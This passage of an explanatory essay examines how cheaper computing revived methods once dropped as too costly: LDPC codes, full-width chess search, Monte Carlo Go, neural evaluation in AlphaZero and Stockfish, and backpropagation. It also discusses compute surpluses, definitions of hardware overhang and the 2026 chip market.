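# When Cheap Computing Brings Back Methods Once Ruled Out as Too Expensive

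## What does it mean for cheap computing to reopen a design choice?

Engineers usually know more than one way to do a job and pick one they can afford to run. When computing gets cheaper, a method they once rejected as too expensive can become practical, and sometimes it beats the methods that replaced it. This has happened with chess programs, medical scanners, computer graphics and neural networks, among others.

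Error-correcting codes are an example. A radio link corrupts some of the bits it carries, so engineers add extra bits that let the receiver find and correct the errors. In his 1960 doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Robert Gallager described a family of these codes, now called low-density parity-check codes. Each check in the code covers only a few bits of the message, and those bits must contain an even number of ones. The receiver starts with an estimate of each bit and of how likely that estimate is to be right. It revises each estimate using the checks that include that bit, and repeats this, often many times, until all the checks come out even. For a long message, this takes far more arithmetic than a receiver of the 1960s could do in time. Engineers chose codes that took less computation to decode, and for about thirty years few people worked on Gallager's.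 In the mid-1990s David MacKay and Radford Neal tried codes of this kind on the computers then available and found that they came close to the limit that Claude Shannon had proved in 1948 for any code on a noisy channel. Wi-Fi, satellite television and 5G phones now use them, with decoders that still follow the scheme in Gallager's thesis.

One could tell a story like this about almost any old idea, so a true case has to meet five conditions. First, someone described the method early, in enough detail for others to try it. Second, people set it aside mainly because it needed too much computing. Third, computing budgets then rose. Fourth, people adopted the method for real work, not just demonstrations. Fifth, a measured result, such as a playing strength or an error rate, lets us compare the method with whatever people used before.

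The condition about cost is the hardest to establish, since engineers seldom write down why they did not use something. A method may have gone unused because there was too little data, because a rival was good enough, or because nobody had yet found the trick that makes it work. Several reasons can apply at once. Cost was the main obstacle to Gallager's codes, but they also had respectable rivals. The condition about budgets is also difficult to establish, because a more efficient algorithm can bring a method within budget even if hardware does not improve. Where both improved, one has to ask how much each contributed.

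### Compute, budgets and surpluses

Clark, Woo and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Desperate Hunt for AI Computing Power Is Upending Silicon Valley* that "compute" is the industry's shorthand for computing power. For comparing methods, it is more useful to define compute strictly, as the number of operations a method uses. For a neural network, the unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. For a chess or Go program, the unit is one position examined. Operation counts stay comparable across decades of hardware, unlike hours or dollars.

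A budget is the compute that someone can use for a task. Either money or time can set the limit. A phone, for example, has a tiny fraction of a second to decode a block of data, and a chess program in a tournament has perhaps a few minutes for a move. Budgets rise when each operation gets cheaper or when somebody decides to spend more. Both have happened in AI, so growth in the compute used for large models doesn't measure how fast computing has become cheaper.

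A compute surplus is computing power beyond what the methods in use, or the data they learn from, can turn into better results. If a forecasting program stops improving after an hour of calculation and its owner has the machine for a day, the owner has 23 hours of surplus. There would be no surplus with a program that kept improving all day. The size of a data centre therefore doesn't show whether its owner has a surplus, and even a rich organisation can leave the people doing the work short of compute. Clark and colleagues report that Google, which had paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back the AI researcher Noam Shazeer, later cut the computing allotment of one of his teams in favour of another project. Shazeer left for OpenAI shortly afterwards.

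A surplus of compute makes an old method that needs a lot of it worth another look, but doesn't guarantee that the method will outperform the alternatives, since some methods use a lot of compute and still give poor results. Which method does better depends on how quickly each improves with more compute, and so on whether the compute budget has passed the crossover point, the budget above which the method that needs more compute gives better results.

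### Hardware overhang is a different idea

Writers on AI risk have a term for what sounds like a similar idea, hardware overhang. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, defines it in *Hardware overhang* as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time developers have the software to run them. The worry is that, if people can switch that hardware to the new use, there will probably be a great many powerful systems soon after the first. AI Impacts contrasts this with the case where the software comes before the hardware is cheap, so the first powerful AI is very expensive to build and such systems stay rare for a while.

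LessWrong, an online forum, defines "computing overhang" differently, as a situation in which new algorithms can exploit existing computing power far more efficiently than before. Its example comes from a 2010 report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Between 1988 and 2003, a benchmark problem in production planning became about 43 million times faster to solve. Better hardware accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000, and better algorithms for a factor of 43,000. This definition emphasizes how wasteful the earlier software was, while AI Impacts' definition depends on how much hardware is available when the software arrives. Either condition can hold without the other, since an efficient new algorithm might appear when there is little hardware to run it on, or a powerful but wasteful one when there is plenty.

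In both definitions, the hardware exists before the software that can make use of it. With a set-aside method, such as Gallager's codes, people had the idea before hardware could make it practical. This is closer to the case that AI Impacts offers as the alternative to an overhang. On the evidence given, the production-planning example would not count as a true return, because most of the gain came from better algorithms, and nothing indicates that anyone knew those algorithms in 1988 and rejected them because they needed too much computation.

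The ideas do overlap in one case, when computing becomes cheap enough for an old method years before anyone thinks to try it again. During those years the hardware is good enough and only the software is missing, though people already know how to write it. Whether the method's return happens as a sudden jump depends partly on how long such gaps last and how much capability builds up in them.

"Overhang" also has a looser use. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) applies it to all the untapped potential that existed before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Factories were making close to 100 million graphics chips (GPUs) a year, mostly for video games, and these could also be used for AI. Vast amounts of text were already digital, and most office work was already done on computers. According to the essay, the world's AI computing capacity has grown by a factor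 of 1,000 since the start of 2022. The essay also gives a doubling time of seven months, which would yield a factor of about 170 over the same period of just over four years. Growth may have been faster in the early years, or one of the figures may be imprecise.

### The machine-learning terms

The revived methods that are best known and matter most for AI safety involve neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function built from layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. These adjustable numbers are called parameters, and a large modern network has billions of them.

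A language model is a neural network that takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability for each possible next token. In training, a computer shows the network examples, measures its error (the "loss") and slightly adjusts every parameter in the direction that would have reduced it. The long first stage of training, on huge amounts of general text, is called pre-training. Inference is the use of the network afterwards, with the parameters fixed. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and inference takes about two. Doubling either the model's size or the amount of text therefore roughly doubles the computation needed for training.

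A recurrent network processes a sequence one token at a time. It keeps an internal state, a list of numbers that summarizes the sequence so far, and uses it in the next step. In early designs, the training signal tended to fade over long sequences. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997, eased this problem with gates that control what the state keeps. But a computer still cannot work on all the steps of a text at once, however many processors it has, because step 500 needs the state from step 499.

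The transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017, dropped the loop. Its attention operation lets each position in a text draw directly on every earlier position, giving more weight to the ones that matter most for the prediction. During training, the computer can handle all positions in parallel, which suits GPUs very well. But the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. The number of layers also fixes how many sequential steps the network can do before it produces a token, whereas a recurrent network can in principle keep repeating its loop.

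### Short of chips, with compute to spare

A shortage and a surplus of computing can exist side by side, as they did in 2026. In late 2025, people were talking about a bubble and predicting that companies would regret their spending on data centres. By April 2026, *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* (Albergotti, 2026) was reporting that several leading AI developers feared they had bought too little. OpenAI had shut down its video product Sora to free computing power for other uses. Second Thoughts attributes the shortage to AI agents, programs that work for minutes or hours on a single request, and reports that Anthropic and other providers tightened their usage limits or began to charge by use. Rents for the H100, an Nvidia chip then about four years old, had been falling, as is normal for ageing hardware, but then began to rise sharply.

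The shortage lasted into the autumn. On 26 August Nvidia's finance chief told investors that the company's chips were "fully utilized across every cloud we serve" and that supply would remain a constraint at least until the end of its 2028 fiscal year, according to *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast* (Duprey, 2026). Nvidia has an obvious interest in saying so, but Clark and colleagues still described compute as in short supply in early October, and on 22 November the H100's rent was nearly 60% higher than a year earlier. The rent figure comes from *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026), in the Chinese-language newspaper Sing Tao (星島日報), which adds that tight credit may explain part of the rise.

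Then rental prices for Nvidia chips began to fall. Parekh (2026) gives several examples in *AI*, an issue of an industry newsletter. SpaceX, which rents out Nvidia chips on a large scale, cut its price for small clusters of the newer Blackwell generation from about $15 per chip-hour to between $10 and $12. Anthropic chose not to renew its lease on about 50,000 older H200 chips, and SpaceX offered them to others at about $5 an hour, when the market rate was $6.53. An index of actual rental deals showed that the price of the B300, a Blackwell chip, had fallen 24% since mid-October. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes "a sudden overhang of supply" (yet another sense of "overhang"). The Information also reported that multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips fell by 30% to 40% within weeks, as relayed on 1 December by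 the Chinese newswire Cailianshe (财联社) in *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026). The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reports that brokers described startups with more servers than they needed.

So by early December the shortage had eased for small clusters and some older chips, but not for the large clusters used to train big models, whose prices were still rising according to a remark by Elon Musk that 财联社 also carries. The unsold servers do not amount to a compute surplus in the sense defined above, because none of the causes 财联社 gives means that AI methods had run out of ways to use more compute. It cites more expensive financing, delays in building data centres, and a new US export rule that temporarily left more chips on the American market.

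The evidence for a surplus of compute comes from the supply of text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) reports that the compute used for pre-training quadruples each year while web text grows by 3% a year, figures taken from two 2024 papers. Over five years, those rates would multiply the compute by about 1,000 and increase the text by 16%.

Compute can grow faster than text without leaving a surplus of compute, because a developer can use the extra to train a bigger model on the same text. But the usual advice is to enlarge both together. The rule that Kim and colleagues cite, called Chinchilla scaling after a 2022 model, is to use about 20 tokens of text per parameter. Training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so under this rule it grows with the square of the number of tokens, and four times the compute requires twice the text. The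 demand for text then doubles every year while the supply grows by 3%. Even a very large stock of text does not last long at that rate. Developers who want small models that take little compute to run use it up even faster, since they train on as many as 2,000 tokens per parameter.

Once the training text runs out, more compute can make a model worse. When Kim and colleagues limited the text to 200 million tokens, the standard recipe eventually gave worse results with more passes over the same text or more parameters, although other recipes could make use of the extra compute. Compute is therefore in surplus only relative to the supply of web text and one way of learning from it. AI as a whole has no such surplus, because developers can also use compute to generate new training text, let models practise on problems with checkable answers, or serve customers. In 2026, serving customers was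 enough by itself to keep most chips busy.

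## What did faster computers change in chess and Go engines?

Chess is the easiest field in which to see methods fall out of use and return, because programmers have argued about them in print since 1950 and ratings show how well each program plays. Chess federations use the Elo system, in which a player rated *d* points above an opponent should score about 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the available points, with a draw counting as half a point. A player with a 200-point lead should therefore score about 76%. Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* gives 2200 as the usual mark of a master and 2500 as the rating a grandmaster needs. Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost to a computer in 1997, peaked at 2851.

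### Looking ahead

A chess program picks its move by trying each legal move, then each reply the opponent could make, then each answer to that reply, and so on. The positions it reaches form a tree, with the current position at the root and a branch for every move. Programmers call one move by one side a ply, so a search of six plies covers three moves by each side. No computer can follow every branch to the end of the game, so the program stops at some depth and scores each position there with a formula called the evaluation function.

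*Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) worked out this design before any computer had played a game. Its sample evaluation function gave a queen 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1, with small corrections for weak pawns and the number of legal moves. The program works backwards from the scores using a rule that programmers call minimax, which assumes that the opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for the program. In one of Shannon's diagrams, the program has three moves, and the worst replies to them lead to scores of +1, −7 and −6, so it plays the move that guarantees +1.

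Shannon described two ways to choose which positions an engine examines. Full-width search, or "type A", covers every legal move to a fixed depth. Selective search, or "type B", covers only the promising moves but follows them further.

Simple arithmetic made full-width search, which examines every legal move, look hopeless. A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and three moves by each side give a billion. A machine that evaluated a million positions a second, a speed Shannon called very optimistic, would need more than 16 minutes to choose a single move. Looking one more move ahead for each side would multiply the work by 1,000 and take more than eleven days. Even with the 16-minute search, the program would play badly, because it would stop after exactly three moves by each side, even in the middle of an exchange of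 queens.

Human masters examine far fewer positions. Shannon cited an experiment by the psychologist Adriaan de Groot in which a master, thinking aloud about one position, considered only 44. Shannon therefore proposed that the program follow captures, checks and other forcing moves until the position is quiet, and only then evaluate it. It should also use a second formula to decide whether each move is worth exploring. He reasoned that because the tree grows a thousandfold at every move, even a little selection would greatly reduce the search.

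The first programs supported his view, though early computers could barely run either strategy. UC Irvine's course notes *ICS 180A, Spring 1997* (1997) describe a full-width program on the MANIAC computer at Los Alamos that took 12 minutes to search four plies on a reduced six-by-six board. A selective program on the IBM 704 searched four plies on a full board in eight minutes and played like a passable amateur. Over the next fifteen years, most programmers chose selective search.

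### Full-width search comes back

Alpha-beta pruning reduces the work without guessing, and it always gives the same result as the complete search. Suppose the program has found a move that keeps the game level, then considers another move and finds a reply that wins a rook for the opponent. It can skip the remaining replies because the second move is already worse than the first.

The saving depends on the order in which the program tries moves. Marsland (1991), in *Computer Chess and Search*, gives the formula for the best case, where the program always tries the best move first. With W moves in every position and a depth of D plies, it has to evaluate W^⌈D/2⌉ + W^⌊D/2⌋ − 1 positions, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Marsland puts the average W for chess at 35. With that value, a complete six-ply search covers 1.8 billion positions, while alpha-beta covers 85,749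 in the best case. Each further ply multiplies the work by about 6 instead of 35, according to Regan.

Researchers knew of this kind of pruning by 1958, but for years they combined it with selective search. David Slate and Larry Atkin at Northwestern University wrote a program called Chess, which used a routine to pick out plausible moves. They grew dissatisfied with the routine, and for the 1973 version they "dumped selective searching in favor of full-width searching", according to a passage quoted in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Chess (Program)*. They described full-width search as ostensibly the more primitive algorithm.

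Searching only plausible moves is risky because good moves often look bad. Shannon had warned that a move that leaves a piece open to capture may be very strong if the opponent can't safely take it. A program that discards such moves at every position in the tree will eventually discard one that matters. The later versions of Slate and Atkin's program, including Chess 4.5, which became a model for other programmers, examined every move and saved time in other ways. They searched to one ply, then two, then three, using each round to improve the move order for the next. They also stored the scores of positions in a table to avoid repeating work when they reached the same position by a different route.

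In 1976, Chess 4.5 entered a tournament in California on a more powerful computer than it had used in the previous year's computer championship. The program itself had not changed, and Frey, in *CHESS 4.5*, treats this as a test of what speed alone can do. The program beat all five of its opponents, who were rated between 1693 and 1784. Slate and Atkin had thought it was a class C player, rated roughly 1400 to 1600. Five games is a small sample, and the opponents had little practice against computers, but comparisons in which only the hardware changes are rare.

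Full-width search came back before computers were nearly as fast as Shannon's imaginary machine. By 1978 Chess 4.7, running on one of the fastest computers of the day, was examining about 3,600 positions a second, less than a two-hundredth of Shannon's million. At 100 seconds a move, it could examine 360,000 positions, enough to search six plies if the moves were in good order. Alpha-beta had reduced the work by a factor of up to 20,000. Full-width search had been set aside mainly because it took too much computation, but faster computers account for only part of its return, and alpha-beta contributed at least as much.

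After that, hardware mattered more. At Bell Laboratories, Ken Thompson and Joe Condon built Belle, a machine with circuits for generating and evaluating chess positions. In December 1978 it beat Chess 4.7 while examining about 5,000 positions a second, and by 1980 it was examining 160,000, according to the Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge*. At that year's world computer championship, Belle tied with Chaos, one of the last selective programs, and then won the playoff convincingly. Marsland calls this perhaps the best evidence up to then that deeper search more than makes up for a lack of chess knowledge. Two years later Belle, which cost $17,000, beat the program Cray Blitz running on a $10 million supercomputer. By 1983 it had a US rating of 2250, making it the first machine to play at master level, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory.

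Cray Blitz began as a selective program, but its developers found that the time they saved by discarding moves was often not worth the risk. When they got a faster computer, they switched to searching every move. The program won the world computer championship in 1983.

Search depth grows slowly with speed, however. If each extra ply takes six times the work, Belle's rise from 5,000 to 160,000 positions a second added just under two plies. Thompson played versions of Belle that searched to different depths against each other and found a gain of about 200 rating points per ply. In a later experiment, he and Condon found smaller gains beyond depth seven.

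Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, recalls wanting to see what would happen if a machine like Belle ran a thousand times faster. By the same arithmetic, that speedup would add almost four plies of search depth. In 1990 experts disagreed about whether the extra depth would be enough. Hans Berliner and colleagues, who had built the rival machine Hitech, concluded that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not lead to world championship play in the foreseeable future. Hsu's group predicted a rating of 3400 from a basic search of 14 or 15 plies.

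Deep Blue, the IBM machine that grew out of Hsu's work, had 480 custom chess chips and examined about 200 million positions a second, about 1,250 times as many as Belle. In May 1997 it beat Kasparov by 3½ to 2½. Regan places Deep Blue's strength between the two predictions. The machine also combined full-width search with selective search. Its designers had concluded from an earlier machine that a program should become more selective as it searches deeper, and that they would have to build more chess knowledge into the hardware.

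### Selection returns inside the search

Later programs went much further in that direction. Regan credits two tricks with much of the gain from software. In late move reductions, the program searches the moves that did best in the previous round to full depth and the rest to a smaller depth. With the null move, the program lets the losing side move twice in a row and can drop the line if that side is still losing. This fails in positions where having to move is a disadvantage, but those occur mostly in endgames, where a program can recognize them. With such tricks, each further ply multiplies the work by less than 2. A search of 20 plies covers about a million positions at a factor of 2, compared with nearly 4 quadrillion at a factor of 6.

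This is close to what Shannon wanted in 1950. The old programs judged each move by a formula and never reconsidered the ones they rejected. A modern program searches each move to a moderate depth, then searches it again, further ahead, in every later round. It can still miss something for a while, but the method now works because search guides the selection, and computers in the 1950s were too slow for that much searching.

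### Go and random games

None of this helped much with Go. A player on the full 19-by-19 board has around 250 legal moves on average, so four plies give about 4 billion positions. Go positions are also hard to score mid-game, because there is no equivalent of counting queens and rooks. Searching deeper improves a chess program even when its evaluation function is crude, but Go programmers had no function that was even crudely reliable. They spent the 1980s and 1990s writing down patterns and rules from human play instead.

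In 1993 the physicist Bernd Brügmann tried a different method in *Monte Carlo Go*. To evaluate a move, his program played many games from that point to the end with nearly random moves and tallied the results. A finished game of Go is easy to score, so the program needed hardly any knowledge beyond the rules. It played at about a beginner's level on a small 9×9 board.

The method needs a lot of compute. The error in a winning chance estimated from *n* random games is about 0.5/√n, so a hundred games give an error of five percentage points. To tell a 51% move from a 50% one, a program needs to cut the error to half a point, which takes 10,000 games. The opening position on the small board has 81 legal moves, so one decision at that accuracy takes about 800,000 games.

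Faster computers could not fix one fault in scoring Go moves by playing random games. A random opponent seldom finds the one good reply to a trap, so a move can score highly even if that reply defeats it. Playing ten times as many random games only makes the wrong score more precise. A program like Brügmann's would therefore soon have had more computing power than it could use to play better.

In 2006 several people found what had been missing, which was to use the random games to build a search tree. Rémi Coulom did this in his program Crazy Stone. Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published a rule under which the program next tries the move with the highest value of w/n + c√(ln N / n). Here *n* is the number of games the program has tried with that move, *w* is how many of them it won, *N* is the total number of games from the position, and *c* is a constant. The first term favours moves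 that have done well, and the second favours moves with few trials. Suppose that *c* is 1 and that after 100 games one move has won 60 of 90 and another 5 of 10. Their values are 0.89 and 1.18, so the program next tries the move with fewer trials. It applies the rule to the opponent's moves too, so it tries a good answer to a trap more and more often, and the trap's score falls.

Crazy Stone won the small-board event at the 2006 Computer Olympiad, and MoGo, by Sylvain Gelly and colleagues, used the new rule with great success soon afterwards. In 2008 MoGo, running on a supercomputer with 800 processors available, beat a professional on the full board with a handicap of nine stones. Desktop computers had become roughly a hundred times faster between Brügmann's paper and Crazy Stone, and the programs needed that speed. But Monte Carlo Go is only partly a case of cheap computing reviving an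 old method, since the 1993 version would not have become strong on 2006 computers. The version that did is a form of selective search that spends most of its simulated games on a few promising moves.

### Neural evaluation

Chess programmers wrote their evaluation functions by hand for decades, though Shannon's paper had already suggested that a higher-level program could learn one by changing the terms and weights according to the results of games. Shannon added that the methods people had thought of so far did not seem very practical. In 1995 Sebastian Thrun's program NeuroChess learned its evaluation with neural networks, but it lost most of its games to an ordinary program. Its network took about a hundred times as long to compute as a hand-written function, which left less time to search deeper, and each extra ply was worth 200 points. The learned evaluation was also not very good.

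In December 2017, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, introduced AlphaZero, which uses a large neural network to estimate the expected result from a position and a probability for each legal move. Its search descends from Monte Carlo Go, but it uses the network's expected result where the older programs played random games, and it explores more heavily the moves to which the network assigns a higher probability. The network started with random parameters and learned only from games the program played against itself. DeepMind had already combined networks with this kind of search in AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

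AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72 in a 100-game match against Stockfish, the strongest conventional chess program. Critics pointed out that Stockfish had a fixed minute for each move and little memory, but AlphaZero also won a longer match under fairer conditions. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero searched 80,000 positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish.

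The number of positions examined is a fair way to compare compute between programs of the same type, but it is misleading here. Based on the published size of its network, AlphaZero needed around 3 billion arithmetic operations for each position, while Stockfish needed a few thousand processor cycles. AlphaZero, running on four of Google's own AI chips, therefore did much more arithmetic per second even though it examined 875 times fewer positions.

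Training took far more computation than playing. *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025) reports that AlphaZero had played about 20 million games against itself by the time it could beat Stockfish. The whole training run took nine hours, but only because DeepMind used about 5,000 chips to produce the games; with one such chip, it would have taken five years.

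DeepMind did not release AlphaZero, but volunteers reproduced the method in Leela Chess Zero, usually called Leela. They shared the computing needed for training by running hundreds of millions of games on their own computers. Leela needs a graphics chip to run well.

A kind of network that needs less computation came from programmers of shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. The Stockfish team adopted it in August 2020 under the name NNUE, for "efficiently updatable neural network". The inputs to the first and largest layer record which piece stands on which square. A move changes only a few of them, so the program keeps the layer's previous output and adds or subtracts the terms that changed. The other layers are very small. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains that an ordinary processor can run the network efficiently, and that the usual alpha-beta search uses its score in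 place of the one from the hand-written evaluation.

The network still halved Stockfish's speed, to a little over 50 million positions a second, but raised its rating by about 100 points, according to Copeland's *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*. Stockfish 12 was the first release with NNUE, and according to the team's release notes, it would typically win at least ten times as many game pairs as it lost in a match against version 11.

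NNUE reduces the computing needed during play by moving most of the work into training. The first network learned from scores that Stockfish's own search had given to millions of positions. For version 14, the Stockfish team combined billions of positions evaluated by Leela with billions from Stockfish. A home computer running Stockfish 14 therefore benefits from an enormous amount of earlier computing, including much of what Leela's volunteers contributed.

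### How much was hardware?

Hardware and software improved together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, divides the progress into three factors: better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, wanted to know how easily people can improve algorithms, because this bears on how fast AI might progress once AI systems do the research. He argued that public information makes it easy to separate the first two factors, but not the third. A program from 2020 may beat one from 1995 partly because it was written for a much faster machine, and it would lose some of that advantage on a 1995 computer.

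Christiano proposed two matches to measure how much of a new program's advantage comes from adaptation to bigger computers. In the first, the old program runs on old hardware, and the experimenter reduces the new program's compute until the two play equally well. In the second, the new program runs on new hardware, and the experimenter increases the old program's compute until it catches up. Each match gives a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old program needs to play as well as the new one. In Christiano's made-up example, the new program wins with 1% of the old hardware, while the old program needs 10,000 times the new hardware. The gain would then be 100 on the old hardware and 10,000 on the new, and adaptation to bigger computers would account for the remaining factor of 100.

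He offered up to $10,000 for a clean version of the experiment. He suggested Fritz, which won the world computer championship in 1995, as the old program and a recent Stockfish as the new one. He wanted to exclude opening books, endgame tables and learned rules of thumb if producing them had taken more compute than anyone could have afforded at the time.

In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) slowed down Stockfish 8, a 2016 chess engine without a neural network, by limiting how many positions it could examine. He ran 10,000 games between Stockfish 8, slower copies of it and a series of older programs. He then used old benchmarks to convert the limits into millions of instructions per second (MIPS), and the MIPS into the years when computers reached those speeds. Stockfish 8 fell to Kasparov's level at 68 MIPS. A 100 MHz Intel 486, on sale in 1994, runs at about 70 MIPS. On this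 estimate, an ordinary desktop computer with 2016 software could have matched Kasparov three years before a supercomputer did.

Hippke estimated the error in the compute figures at about 20%, and certainly less than 50%. It matters more that he kept memory constant, although machines in 1994 had much less, and that programs' ratings come mostly from games against other programs. As Regan points out, those games do not connect the ratings to the human scale, so "Kasparov's level" is approximate.

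In July 2021 Hippke repeated the experiment and described the method more fully in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*. He measured Stockfish's speed on old processors directly instead of estimating it from MIPS, and the date moved from 1994 to about 1997. Programs of the time running on ordinary PCs reached that level only around 2006, so the gap is still about ten years. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) also gives 2006 as the year the top program's rating passed the top human's.

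The later date may be too cautious. Hippke lists a 1995 Pentium at 6,200 positions a second, or about 140,000 positions in his baseline of 22.5 seconds per move. In his results, that is enough for a rating near 2980. He warns that the speeds he assigns to years before 2000 could be off by a factor of a few, so the date can't be much more precise than the mid-1990s.

In his results, Stockfish 8 reached Kasparov's rating by examining around 100,000 positions per move. Deep Blue, at 200 million positions a second and three minutes a move, could examine 36 billion. If the ratings are even roughly comparable, better software had cut the number of positions needed to play at that level by a factor of several hundred thousand.

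Extra compute improved an engine's play much less when the engine already had a lot of it. Halving the number of positions Stockfish 8 searched per move lowered its rating by 14 points when it started from 17.5 million, and by 335 points when it started from 8,500. This helps explain why NNUE succeeded. By 2020 Stockfish was fast enough to give up half its speed for a better evaluation and lose little from the slower search. The same trade would have made a 1995 program much weaker.

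Hippke also tried Leela, which reached a rating of about 3000 on a 200 MHz Pentium. Stockfish 8 reached the same rating with about half the compute. Hippke calls Leela's scaling to slow machines considerably worse, though a factor of two is small compared with the other numbers here. Memory is probably the bigger obstacle, because some old machines could not hold a large network. Hippke also found that Leela gained slightly faster than Stockfish with more compute, so it overtakes Stockfish at some point.

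In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke describes the opposite experiment, running an old program on new hardware. He first tried Rebel 6, a strong program of the 1990s, which lost all 1,000 games against a modern Stockfish. Losing every game shows that the gap in strength is large but not how large. Based on the ratings then on record, he could expect only one draw in about 2,200 games.

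Hippke then compared a closer pair, Stockfish 3 from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021. Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times as much compute (range 30 to 35) to match Stockfish 13. Over the same eight years, the best processor for under $1,000 became about 8 times faster at running Stockfish. With 8 times as much compute, Stockfish 3 gained 189 rating points. That is half of the 379-point gap between the two versions on a rating list that includes many programs. It is only 30% of the 631-point gap the Stockfish team found by playing versions against each other, but that method inflates differences. Hippke concluded that hardware explains 30% to 50% of the progress and software the rest.

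All of these games were played at 30 seconds or less for the whole game, and he only assumed that longer games would give the same result. Stockfish 13 also has a neural network, so its side of the comparison includes the compute used to train it. The factor of 32 is only one of the two numbers Christiano asked for. Nobody measured the other, which is how little compute Stockfish 13 needs on a 2013 machine to beat Stockfish 3.

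Hippke later ran a comparison with Fritz too, and Christiano drew some rough figures from the graphs. With Stockfish 8's algorithms, a team could have won the 1995 championship on about one-fiftieth of the winner's compute. Modern hardware would have cut the winner's spending by far more than a factor of 1,000, so hardware progress mattered more at the 1995 level of play. At modern levels software seems to matter much more, because, as Christiano reads the graphs, adding compute basically can't bring the old algorithms up to modern performance. The second of his two matches therefore has no number, and the third factor, adaptation to bigger computers, remains unmeasured. It looks large, but the gain on a modern budget could be a factor of many thousands, or Fritz might be unable to catch up with any amount of compute.

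Neural networks make the three factors hard even to define. A commenter under Christiano's post gave the example of KataGo, an open-source Go program. It holds a rank of 5 dan on a popular Go server while running on a single processor core with one trial per move, which means almost no search. Old programs could not reach that rank even on large computing clusters. The commenter argued that most of the improvement came from hardware that made neural networks practical, since the search methods go back to older literature. Nobody, the commenter added, could have trained such a network on a computer from twenty years earlier. Christiano's rules would exclude anything a program had learned with that much compute, which would leave very little of KataGo to test.

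## How did neural networks go from too expensive to standard?

The networks in AlphaZero, KataGo and Stockfish all learn by backpropagation, which is decades older than any of them. Control engineers published the basic idea in the early 1960s, according to *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998). Neural network researchers did not widely adopt it until the mid-1980s, and most computer vision researchers switched to networks with many layers only after 2012.

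### How backpropagation works

Training a network requires calculating how the error would change if each parameter increased slightly. A computer could change one parameter at a time and rerun the network, but a network with 10,000 parameters would then need 10,000 runs for one small adjustment. Backpropagation calculates all 10,000 effects with one forward run and one backward run, and the backward run takes only about twice as much arithmetic as the forward one.

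In the forward run, each unit *j* adds up its weighted inputs to get a total, aⱼ = Σᵢ wⱼᵢxᵢ, and passes on f(aⱼ), where f is the unit's nonlinear function. The computer stores these values and compares the network's final output with the right answer. Then it works back from the last layer, calculating for each unit a number δⱼ, which is how fast the error changes as aⱼ changes. A unit in an earlier layer affects the error only through the units it feeds, so its δ follows from theirs:

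δⱼ = f′(aⱼ) · Σₖ wₖⱼδₖ

Here f′ is the slope of f, and the sum runs over the units *k* in the next layer. The error's sensitivity to the weight wⱼᵢ is δⱼxᵢ, and the computer subtracts a small multiple of this from the weight.

The formula also shows why deep networks, those with many layers, were hard to train. Each layer multiplies the signal by another factor of f′ on the way back. For the S-shaped logistic function, a common choice at the time, the slope is never more than ¼. Unless large weights make up for it, ten layers shrink the signal by a factor of about a million, and the first layers hardly learn. The training signal in early recurrent networks faded for the same reason.

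Even shallow networks were slow to train. In 1989 Yann LeCun's group at Bell Laboratories trained a network with fewer than 10,000 parameters to read handwritten digits from postal codes. Training took 23 passes through 7,291 small images, which took three days on a workstation. In 2022 a laptop did the same job in about 90 seconds. Hooker (2020) writes in *The Hardware Lottery* that ordinary processors were also badly suited to the work. They fetch data from memory through a single channel, so they spend much of their time waiting when they multiply large tables of weights.

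### Why researchers gave up on deep networks

Bottou (2017) recalls in *Foreword (Perceptrons. Reissue of the 1988 expanded edition)* that neural network research "died again" after the late 1980s and reappeared two decades later as deep learning. Papers from the period give several reasons for the decline, and computing cost is only one of them.

Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, objected to neural networks on statistical grounds. They split a method's expected squared error, apart from unavoidable noise, into bias² + variance. Bias is how far off the method's average answer is, taken over all the training sets it might have received. Variance is how much its answers change from one training set to another. A network that assumes little about its task has low bias but high variance, and it needs an enormous number of examples to reduce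 that variance. They wrote that "parallel architectures and fast hardware do not help here" and concluded that the networks of the day were largely inadequate for difficult problems in perception. If everyone had reasoned this way, neural networks would not count as a method brought back by cheap computing, because cost would have had little to do with their neglect.

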